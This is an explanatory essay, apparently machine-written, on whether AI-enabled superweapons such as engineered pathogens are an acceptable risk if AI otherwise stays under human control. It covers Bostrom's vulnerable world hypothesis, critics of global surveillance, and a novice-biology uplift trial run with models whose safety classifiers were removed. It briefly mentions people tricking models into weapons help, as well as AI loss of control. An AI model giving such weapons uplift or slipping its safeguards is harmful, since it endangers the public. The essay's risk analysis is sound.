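# AI and superweapons: is the risk acceptable if society otherwise stays in control?

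## What a superweapon scenario is

A superweapon is a weapon that can kill a large share of a population, disable a country or overturn the balance of power, whether or not anyone has built it yet. In a superweapon scenario, artificial intelligence (AI) makes it possible for some people to acquire such a weapon, while governments continue to function and AI systems stay under human direction. Writers on AI risk usually distinguish this danger from the better-known one that AI systems will escape human control. The question is whether a society that had dealt with uncontrolled AI could reasonably accept the risk from superweapons.

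One superweapon scenario takes place in an ordinary country some years from now. Courts, elections and the police work normally. AI systems do only what their users ask, and anyone can rent one as good as a leading scientist. Five people with a grievance and no training in biology rent such a system. Over some months, it guides them through making a contagious pathogen and helps them find the mistake when something goes wrong. They release the pathogen, and several million people die.

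The outline of the scenario comes from Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that a great deal of danger would remain even if nobody had to worry about AI going rogue. Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and few people today have both. Someone able to make a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. A good enough AI assistant would give the ability to people who have only the motive.

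The scenario rests on two assumptions. The first is that the weapon is available, meaning that the people who want it can get it to work with the money and time they have. This excludes plots that fail in the laboratory, and harms that AI might do through disinformation or lost jobs, however serious those are. The people could be a lone attacker, a terrorist group or a state.

The other assumption is that society is otherwise governed. This excludes AI systems that act against their operators, states that have already collapsed, and a ruler who uses AI to seize total power. (Amodei covers that last danger in a separate chapter and says it should probably worry people substantially more.) In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a study for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, Samuel Martin (2024) says such a world requires AI to advance gradually enough, over years,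 for human organisations to remain the main actors. AI systems must also be obedient or limited enough that their disobedience isn't the larger worry.

Both assumptions are made for the sake of argument, not as forecasts. Someone who doubts that AI will stay obedient has a reason to think the scenario unlikely, but can still ask whether it would be acceptable. The second assumption describes society only up to the moment of the attack, and a bad enough attack could make it false afterwards.

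### Three routes to a weapon

Felix Choussat, in *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an article on the web forum LessWrong, distinguishes three ways AI could contribute. AI could widen access to existing weapons, help people design new ones, or carry out the attack itself.

How far AI widens access to an existing weapon depends on what makes the weapon hard to build. Choussat argues that much of the difficulty of building a nuclear bomb is physical, since even someone with free expert advice would still have to pay for enrichment and heavy industry. For biological weapons, most of the difficulty is a lack of know-how, which AI can supply. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. The cult had plenty of money, but its attempt to make biological weapons failed because its members did not understand the organisms they were growing,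 and the gas it released in the subway was impure. With technical help, Choussat writes, the cult's weapons would have been "many orders of magnitude more lethal".

That is a guess, and one of Choussat's own footnotes complicates it. The cult had earlier produced much purer gas. Its leaders destroyed the plant after a spill because they feared that somebody would alert the police, and the gas used in the subway was made in a makeshift laboratory a few days before the attack. So ignorance explains the failed biological weapons fairly well, but the low death toll in the subway was partly due to fear of the police. An AI adviser would have helped with the ignorance, but not obviously with the fear. That fear could also hold back attackers in a superweapon scenario, where the police still function.

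New weapons are more speculative. Choussat's two main candidates are swarms of cheap autonomous drones and "mirror life", meaning bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that all known organisms use. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of those molecules, so mirror bacteria might spread through people, animals and plants with little resistance. In 2024 a group of scientists urged that nobody create them. According to Amodei, the report behind that warning estimated that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within "one to few decades", and their effects remain very uncertain. AI might make it possible to create them sooner.

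Any such list is probably incomplete. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a guide from a career-advice organisation, notes that physicists first theorised nuclear weapons only twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 from all unforeseen human-made risks, whether or not they involve AI, at 1 in 30. 80,000 Hours thinks that large companies and powerful governments are more likely than terrorists to control an AI that could invent a weapon, though terrorists might steal a model, download one or trick one into helping. Some of the relevant tools are already available outside the big companies. BISI's briefing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of general-purpose AI by an international panel of experts, describes researchers who used AI models to generate a significantly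 modified virus from scratch, and notes that this ability exists whatever safeguards the leading developers adopt.

Choussat's third route involves AI agents, systems that plan and act over many steps with little supervision. He writes mostly about superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at everything, and imagines millions of copies dividing up espionage, weapons research and fighting. Only his discussion of "intent-aligned" AI, which acts on the goals of whoever commands it, belongs to the superweapon scenario. A weak version of this already exists. Amodei reports that large-scale AI-led cyberattacks have taken place, some for state espionage, though he expects cyberattacks to kill far fewer people than biological attacks.

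Obedient AI agents would also remove the check that comes from needing other people's help. Amodei observes that dictators depend on people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse. The same presumably holds for a terrorist conspiracy, since any extra member might back out or go to the police.

Choussat sees price as the link between the routes. The skills that make a model useful in medicine or computer security are often the ones that would help with a weapon, so developers will keep improving them, and the cost of training a model with any given skill tends to fall. In a reply under *AI and Cheap Weapons*, its author apparently plays down the danger that companies will knowingly release weapons-capable models. He expects cheaper training to spread the ability anyway, much as cheap computing spread cryptography that governments had tried to keep for themselves.

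### Misuse, loss of control and uplift

*Misuse* is harm that a person or group deliberately causes with an AI system that does what they ask. *Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems pursue goals their operators did not choose, and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates the two by cause, placing biological and chemical weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) groups risks by consequence, and puts loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities in one class because both could do widespread damage that is hard to reverse. The division by cause is more useful here because police, export controls and customer checks all work on people, who are the cause of misuse.

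The boundary is not sharp. Martin uses "misuse" for any catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions, including reckless deployment as well as malice. He also notes that almost nobody wants to destroy humanity, so even a deliberate attack may have results the attackers never intended. If terrorists aim a virus at one country and it spreads worldwide, that is still misuse in the narrower sense, because they lost control of the virus rather than the AI.

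*Uplift* is how much AI increases a person's ability to do a task, compared with the internet and other existing tools. The comparison is needed because much dangerous knowledge is already public. Amodei recalls sceptics saying in 2023 that language models added nothing to what Google could find. By mid-2025, he writes, Anthropic's measurements showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas of biology.

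A multiplier like that is little help in judging risk without the starting probability. Tripling the chance of success gives 3 in 10,000 if it began at 1 in 10,000, but 3 in 10 if it began at 1 in 10. The figure also comes from a company's tests of its own models, not from real attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more cautious assessment. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it remains substantially uncertain how much AI raises the danger in the real world, given the practical barriers to making biological and chemical weapons.

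### How large a risk, and acceptable to whom

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophic risks as risks of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. An existential catastrophe is much worse, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The attack by the five people above would be catastrophic but not existential, because several million deaths are about 0.1% of humanity or less.

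A common way to compare risks of such different sizes is *expected harm*, the probability of an event multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause. Take a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that kills 80,000 people, and a 1 in a million chance of an event that kills all 8 billion people alive:

0.1 × 80,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

The two events are equal by this measure, but society can recover from only one of them. After the accident, the country still has hospitals to treat the injured and a parliament that can find out what went wrong and change the law. The other event leaves no survivors, and so no later generations. Anyone who cares about recovery therefore needs to know the worst outcome as well as the product.

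Opinion surveys tend not to separate how likely a scenario is from how bad it would be. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 73% of those asked had "substantial" or "extreme" concern that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. As 80,000 Hours reports, the answers do not show whether respondents thought this was likely, disastrous, or both.

A good estimate of a risk's size would not settle whether the risk is acceptable. A risk can be small, tolerated, or justified to the people exposed to it. Tolerating a risk only means that those who could reduce it leave it alone, while justifying it requires reasons that the people exposed could accept, such as a fair share of the benefits or a say in the decision. Amodei gives a good example of a risk that was tolerated without being shown to be small or justified. No federal rule in the United States required companies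 that make genetic material to order to screen what their customers wanted, and in one study 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that should have alarmed them. The government's tolerance of this is not evidence that the risk was small, let alone that anyone had justified it to the public.

The risk of a superweapon is hard to justify because most of the potential victims have no dealings with the AI company or its customers. People can accept a danger to themselves in exchange for a useful product, but the company selling it can't accept that danger on behalf of a stranger in another country. Economists call harm to such outsiders an externality. Chin classifies the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "internalized", his term for harm that falls mainly on those directly involved, but that seems wrong for a contagious disease.

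### Decay, totalitarianism and war

Martin sorts the catastrophes that people could cause with AI by how they end. In *war*, states destroy one another, perhaps with weapons worse than nuclear ones. In *totalitarianism*, a group gains lasting control over most of humanity. In *decay*, society becomes more and more fragile without a single great war or takeover. Decay also includes AI-made weapons that kill outside a war, so the spread of superweapons to small groups belongs there. A state's superweapon belongs mostly under war.

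In "21st Century Visigoths", Martin's story of spreading weapons, cheap drones, cyberweapons and pathogens reach small groups faster than governments can build defences. A terrorist cell releases a virus to hurt the United States and its allies, and within months it kills more than half the world's population. Many people still have the technology, so whatever the survivors rebuild faces the same threat. Martin calls the result a "permanently vulnerable world", an idea close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

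If the chance of another such attack is 1% a year once the method has spread, the chance of at least one more is about 40% within fifty years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about 63% within a century. An attack with a single stolen weapon might kill just as many people without creating this continuing risk. Whether society recovers depends on both the death toll and whether the weapon can be made scarce again.

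Martin gives the story 5 out of 10 for plausibility and 8 out of 10 for severity. These are intuitive rankings, not percentages. A takeover by uncontrolled AI would get about 4 for plausibility on the same scale. But Martin scores plausibility on the assumption that AI advances fairly slowly, so the comparison doesn't show that misuse is the likelier disaster. Elsewhere, Martin says misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, plausibly accounts for most existential risk.

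He also has doubts about his own story, which assumes that defences fail to keep up and that governments do not clamp down even after clear warnings. He mentions in passing that he found no weapon that could do damage on a global scale without scarce materials, which I think weakens the story more. If that is right, the assumption that a weapon is available is the weaker of the two, at least for small groups.

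Clamping down also has risks. In "Freedom in Security", another of Martin's stories, Western governments watch their citizens ever more closely in response to the threat of rogue AI and to terrorists using AI-enabled weapons. The measures are meant to be temporary but become permanent. That outcome counts as totalitarianism, and a government could reach it while trying to prevent decay.

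## Easy nukes: a weapon that anyone could make

Martin's stories present a choice between the spread of weapons and permanent surveillance. The best-known treatment of that dilemma is a thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford. He imagines that nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make. AI hardly appears in the story, so readers don't have to settle what AI will be able to do before thinking about a world where anyone can destroy a city.

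In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was so annoyed that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind reactors and bombs. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one.

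Bostrom then imagines changing one fact, so that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

### How the secret gets out

Szilard sees the danger at once and wants to keep the discovery secret. But other physicists will soon have the same idea, and he can't persuade them to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret.

He goes to Albert Einstein, and together they alert President Roosevelt, as they did in reality. Suppose the government responds by banning nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories. Universities close their physics departments and expel staff and students, who wonder what the government is hiding. Some work it out and tell their friends to show how clever they are. Somebody who opposes the ban publishes the method in protest. Laboratory staff let details slip, spies carry them abroad, and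 foreign scientists make the discovery independently.

Bostrom points out that as more people become able to take some action alone, the chance that at least one of them does so approaches certainty. If 500 people know a secret and each has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that they all keep quiet is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

The government could try to remove the materials instead, and after the first nuclear explosions it would probably have public support. It could stop glass production and seize batteries, but broken glass would still lie all over the country, some people would hide batteries, and no modern society can give up metal. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and a few who were curious would blow up one city after another. The survivors would leave the cities. Governments would raid homes, pay informants and execute people on the spot for owning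 forbidden materials.

In the pessimistic version, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble another bomb from the ruins. People still remember the method, so the danger returns as soon as they can make glass and generate electricity again.

The United States of the 1930s had courts, police and a competent president. In this story it still fails, not because its government is weak or wicked, but because it has no way to stop a very small number of its citizens from using a weapon that anyone could make.

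### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has invented one yet, which he attributes to luck, and a technology can't be uninvented once it exists.

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Stated precisely, it holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which has three features:

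1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to commit illegal acts, even acts that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially where vital national security interests are at stake.
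3. Diverse motivations. People and states have the usual wide range of human motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls those few the *apocalyptic residual*.

Well-run countries fit this description. Every government forbids murder, but some people still commit it. A country can survive that as long as no single murderer can kill a million people.

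Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Of the 8 billion people alive today, 15% is 1.2 billion. The shares of the world population killed in the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic add up to less than half of that 15%. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15% or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

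He mentions a version of the hypothesis that sets the threshold at extinction, but a lower threshold suits his purpose better because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic prevention. People would accept a lot of prevention to avoid things much less bad than extinction. Someone who deeply distrusts state surveillance, for example, would presumably accept more of it if nothing else could stop the occasional destruction of a whole region.

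Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### How easy, and how destructive

Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a *Type-1 vulnerability*. This is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes civilizational devastation extremely likely. (His other types cover accidents, states with a reason to strike first, and damage that builds up from many small acts, as with climate change.)

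The more damage one attack does, the harder it can be to carry out while still threatening civilization. Bostrom explains this with variations on the easy nukes story.

In the "very easy nukes" scenario, anyone can build a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, with no special skill. This is clearly a Type-1 vulnerability, although no single bomber could destroy civilization, since building hundreds of bombs and carrying them to hundreds of cities would still be a huge task for one person. But hundreds of people would each destroy a city, and they wouldn't have to know about one another.

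In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five semi-skilled people must work for a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks this might not be a civilizational vulnerability, since most cities would probably escape destruction. But well-funded terrorists would become much more dangerous.

"Moderately easy bio-doom" also takes five people a year of work, but they produce a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. This scenario meets the threshold, and he expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years. Groups that would have used such an agent have existed, including Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo.

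The scenario in which five people with a rented AI system kill several million falls somewhere between the last two. One such attack would be among the worst crimes in history, but at 4 million deaths per attack, it would take 300 attacks to reach Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion.

*Illustration 1: attacks per year.* The expected number of attacks is the number of people able to attack, multiplied by the share of them willing to do so in a given year. Suppose that share is one in a million:

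1,000,000,000 people able × 0.000001 = 1,000 attacks a year

100,000 people able × 0.000001 = 0.1 attacks a year, or one every ten years

If each attack kills 100,000 people, the first case means 100 million deaths a year, and the total reaches 1.2 billion in twelve years. The second case averages 10,000 deaths a year, which is terrible, but countries could survive it. If each attack killed billions, they could not survive the second case either.

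The inputs are invented. Bostrom does think it plausible that more than one person in a million would not be deterred by any punishment, but nobody has measured this, and he doesn't say how many such people would act in any one year.

*Illustration 2: surviving a repeated risk.* Take the case of one attempt every ten years, and suppose that half of all attempts succeed. The chance of a success is then about 5% a year. If a single success ends civilization, the chance of surviving is:

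0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 over ten years

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08 over fifty years

So a danger that is unlikely to strike in any one year would probably strike within a lifetime. The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, but in reality it could fall or rise. A failed attempt would alert the police and speed up work on defences. It would also show everyone with similar aims that such an attack is possible, and Bostrom expects imitators.

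Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, built a model of this kind with two parameters, one for the spread of biotechnology, which he estimated from the research database PubMed, and one for psychology and society. Even with optimistic assumptions about the second, the model gives human civilization a median survival time of decades to centuries. After 80 times the median, or roughly 80 halvings, only one civilization in 10²⁴ would remain. The model has the same weakness as the illustrations, since it depends heavily on the psychological parameter and the evidence for that parameter is thin.

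How long the danger lasts matters as much as its size in any year. *The Time of Perils* (2025), a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, notes that if extinction risk stays high for the foreseeable future, humanity will probably die out fairly soon whatever it does now. A society might reasonably accept ten dangerous years while it builds a defence, but it has much less reason to accept the same yearly risk indefinitely.

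### Four ways to stabilise the world

Bostrom considers four ways to keep a vulnerable world from disaster: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing people far more effectively, and establishing effective global governance.

Stopping technology is unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. A more modest policy is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, for instance, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth an easier route to a bomb. This policy gives society more time, but it doesn't help if the destructive technology keeps its advantage permanently.

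Changing people's motives would reduce the risk only slightly. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be. It might let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, and he treats these as roughly equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is therefore uncertain over about four powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. That range covers about 0.3 powers of ten (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), which is about 7.5% of the four.

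This leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far policing could go. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around their neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. When something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send the police. The Orwellian names are deliberate. He calculates that such a system would cost about $140 per person per year, so it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP.

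The harms of total surveillance matter more than its financial cost. A government that can see everything can find its opponents as easily as it finds bomb-makers, and people who know they may be watched become careful about what they say. Bostrom also expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

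Policing within countries isn't enough for the worst weapons. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single state that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps because it valued their privacy, would endanger everyone else. Some authority would have to be able to overrule that state. Under the hypothesis, this could be a world institution or one dominant superpower.

Waiting until the danger is obvious may not work. The superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would also take many years to build, but there might be only hours or days of warning before a new weapon spread. Bostrom therefore considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused, though he admits this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism".

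He concludes that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger surveillance and global government, and that the more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger this reason is. But he thinks other considerations might outweigh it, and he does not recommend any of these measures.

### Is destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the real world is moving towards easy nukes. He wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that guns, bombs, germs or hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more harm, though many people in technology say they do.

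He quotes Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. This is more plausible than it sounds, since anyone could always set fire to a crowded wooden town. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons using an index of lethality. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do.

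*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold from 1925 to its peak in the 1980s. Nearly all of that growth was in the hands of states, so the figure is compatible with Hanson's point about individuals, even though it seems to contradict it. A reader of his post gave a better reply, noting that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build. That cost is therefore a poor guide to the danger from someone who steals a bomb or copies software.

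Hanson's objection works well against people who say the trend is already visible. It is weaker against Bostrom, because a black ball could appear without a prior trend. In the story, a graph of what one person could destroy would have looked flat until the day Szilard had his idea.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen develops this reply. He uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, cheap instructions that would let ordinary people cause a catastrophe. One argument against the existence of such recipes is that anything so easy would already have happened by accident. Nielsen answers that accidents cover only a tiny fraction of what is possible, while someone who understands the science can search in the right place.

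Nielsen's example is a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Ordinary fires can't burn there, so the inhabitants don't know what fire is. Once they learn enough chemistry, one of them makes a little oxygen and a spark, which sets the magnesium alight. The burning magnesium takes oxygen from the carbon dioxide, so the fire spreads across the planet. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example still illustrates his point that ignorance could be all that protects a civilization, without the civilization knowing it.

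He also shows that the price of nuclear weapons has little to do with energy. Electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000. An American B83 bomb cost about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars, although only a state with a weapons industry could get that price. A first bomb is expensive because of everything else that goes into making it, and no law of nature guarantees that those things will stay expensive.

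None of this shows that a recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis, and concedes that nobody can test either view in the usual way, since both concern all the technologies that people might ever invent. Even discovering a cheap world-ending weapon would not prove that the discovery had been nearly inevitable. In a later essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he admits that the past four centuries look encouraging. Individuals gained power while violence fell, perhaps because institutions and shared norms provided safety faster than technology created danger.

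Nielsen nevertheless thinks that people will probably find recipes for ruin if science continues under present institutions, and that artificial superintelligence would make this happen sooner. He acknowledges that this view rests on an intuition that physicists tend to have and economists don't. It is therefore a reason to take the possibility seriously, but not evidence of how likely it is. Like Amodei, he thinks that even an obedient system could be disastrous because of how much power it confers.

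### Is strong government the larger danger?

Even if the hypothesis is true, strong government could do more harm than the weapon it is meant to stop. Hanson complains that Bostrom looks for new advantages of strong government without looking equally hard for new disadvantages. He adds that extreme cases are a poor basis for law, because there are extreme but unlikely scenarios on both sides and they are very hard to weigh against each other.

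Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes the fullest case against the remedy, based purely on catastrophic risk. Tabarrok guesses that at least 15% of the world's population would resist a global surveillance state. Killing them would by itself meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The state would also have good reasons to keep nuclear weapons for use against rebels, and to suppress any technology that might shift the balance of power, including technology that protects people. And it might not use its power well, just as governments have the power to abolish wasteful farm subsidies but mostly don't.

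The 15% is only a guess, but other writers give reasons to think that a bad world government would be unusually hard to remove. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that people harmed by a world government's policies would have nowhere else to go. Econlib's *What the Future* (2005) argues that totalitarian states are most vulnerable when power passes to a new leader. As long as free countries exist, such a state must either expose its future leaders to outside ideas or fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind. Hanson's later *Beware Competent World Govt* raises a different worry, that such a government might be very good at pursuing the wrong goals.

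Tabarrok would rather rely on "antidotes", such as cheap vaccines against engineered viruses. He argues that faster progress on many fronts makes an antidote more likely to arrive before the weapon or soon after it. A reader objected that inventing a defence is different from deploying it. The defence may have to work everywhere, all the time, because an attacker may have to succeed only once, in one place. Tabarrok answered that he counts something as an antidote only if it is powerful and cheap enough, say a $1 vaccine dose against a virus that costs $5 per infection. This answers the objection only by definition, and is no reason to expect that every weapon will have such an antidote or that people will receive it in time.

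Readers also accused Tabarrok of attacking a proposal that Bostrom only analyses. Tabarrok admitted to some loose wording, but he could fairly point to the paper's summary, where Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with such inventions would require real-time worldwide surveillance. Bostrom's claim applies only if a technology devastates civilization by default and is available to very many people, in which case ordinary defences have, by assumption, already failed.

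Bostrom responds to the fear of tyranny by suggesting that designers could build in safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to agree before the system operates and showing officials only what they need to see. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a much worse one begun in a panic. Nielsen, who finds the Panopticon repellent, asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" is possible, meaning a system with very strong guarantees that it protects liberty while it suppresses catastrophic weapons. He has no design to offer, but he is encouraged that most past surveillance systems had little outside oversight, because that leaves obvious improvements to try.

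The case for surveillance therefore depends on how large the danger is. Suppose a world surveillance system had a 1% chance each year of turning into a lasting tyranny. That risk would be terrible to accept in order to remove a 0.1% yearly chance of devastation, but arguably worth accepting to remove a 5% chance. Nobody knows either probability, which is a good reason to begin with narrow measures that are easy to reverse. Bostrom suggests starting with background checks in some biology laboratories and tighter checks on who buys the supplies they use.

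### What a governed society can absorb

A society can withstand attacks if it recovers from each one before the damage adds up. For weapons that destroy part of a city, this mostly depends on how often attacks succeed. If there were one attempt every ten years and police stopped only half of them, the country would survive, even though the police would be failing badly.

Society could not recover from a weapon that ends civilization in one use, so prevention would have to be nearly perfect. If people accepted a 1% chance of such an attack succeeding over a century, the yearly chance would have to stay below about 0.01%. With one attempt every ten years, the police and other defences would have to stop 999 attempts out of 1,000. If a thousand times as many people gained the ability, and were just as willing to use it, defences would have to stop all but one attempt in a million, which no police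 force has achieved against any crime.

If a weapon takes five semi-skilled people a year to make, the police have something to find, because the group has to buy equipment and rent space, and any of them may talk. One person who needs only an afternoon leaves almost no trace. An AI assistant that replaces four of the five people, or shortens the year to a month, makes the attack harder to detect as well as easier to attempt, even if the weapon is no more destructive than before.

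A risk isn't acceptable just because society could absorb the attack. Bostrom's threshold is the point where drastic prevention might be justified. A weapon that killed 4 million people every ten years would fall far below it, but those people would still have had no say in the matter. In the easy nukes scenario, the danger comes from a fact of physics, so there is nobody to ask for a justification. But when an AI model provides the missing skill, a company has decided to release the model and a government has decided to allow it, and both can owe the public a reason.

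## An engineered pathogen made by a small group

An engineered pathogen is a virus or bacterium that someone has built or altered in a laboratory. A contagious one suits a small group better than almost any other weapon, because the attackers need to make only a little and their victims spread it. The worst version of such an attack is Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom", and a milder one is the attack in which five people with a rented AI system kill several million. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever caused an epidemic with an engineered pathogen, but whether that will last depends on why it hasn't happened so far.

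### Motive and ability

Amodei's explanation is that the motive and the ability to kill on a large scale rarely occur in the same person. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one person in a million wants to kill on a large scale, or 8,000 people worldwide, and one in 10,000 could make a plague. If the two traits were unrelated, about 0.8 people would have both. If people with the motive were also ten times less likely to have the skill, the figure would be 0.08. Now suppose AI gives the skill to one person in ten, whatever their character. Then 800 people would have both, because AI would have enlarged the pool of able people and removed the need for the long training that used to filter out most of the dangerous ones.

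The filter has never been perfect. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, which is one reason more people didn't die.

Many terrorists have also been to university. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei granting that many are "at least relatively well-educated". This is weaker evidence against his argument than it looks, because as long as serious attacks are difficult, the attackers who get far enough to be noticed will tend to be the able ones. Amodei is more worried about disturbed, unpredictable people without skills, who might gain the most from AI.

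Aum Shinrikyo is the best historical test of the argument because the cult had the motive, money, educated members and several years to work, yet its biological weapons failed. The man who led its work on germs had done graduate research in biology. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but the strain was harmless and nobody is thought to have died.

So the cult was educated but lacked skill, as Amodei's argument requires. An AI system that could catch a half-trained biologist's mistakes might have turned that failure into a massacre. But if a graduate with a laboratory and a large budget failed, an AI system that only brings a beginner to undergraduate level adds little danger. The danger AI adds depends on how much of the missing skill it can supply, which researchers have begun to measure directly.

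### What beginners managed in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, working alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic code. The virus they were trying to make was harmless.

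The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial assuming rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without.

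Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could swing the result. If two more people with AI had succeeded, that group would have come out ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

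Other measures favoured the people with AI. About 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and 21 of these were completed by more people in the AI group than in the other group.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anywhere from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. Under the model, the probability that AI helped was 85.5%. Anthropic's figure from the same period, the doubling or tripling that Amodei reports, is higher but overlaps with that interval.

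The trial was easier than a real plot in some ways. Participants had a stocked storeroom and no reason to hide, and the researchers had separated the tasks and simplified some of them. In other ways it was harder. A real group could take years, study at home and recruit someone with a degree, while the participants had eight weeks, no outside help and only four hours of training in how to use AI. Four in ten of those with AI never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

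### Wrong advice

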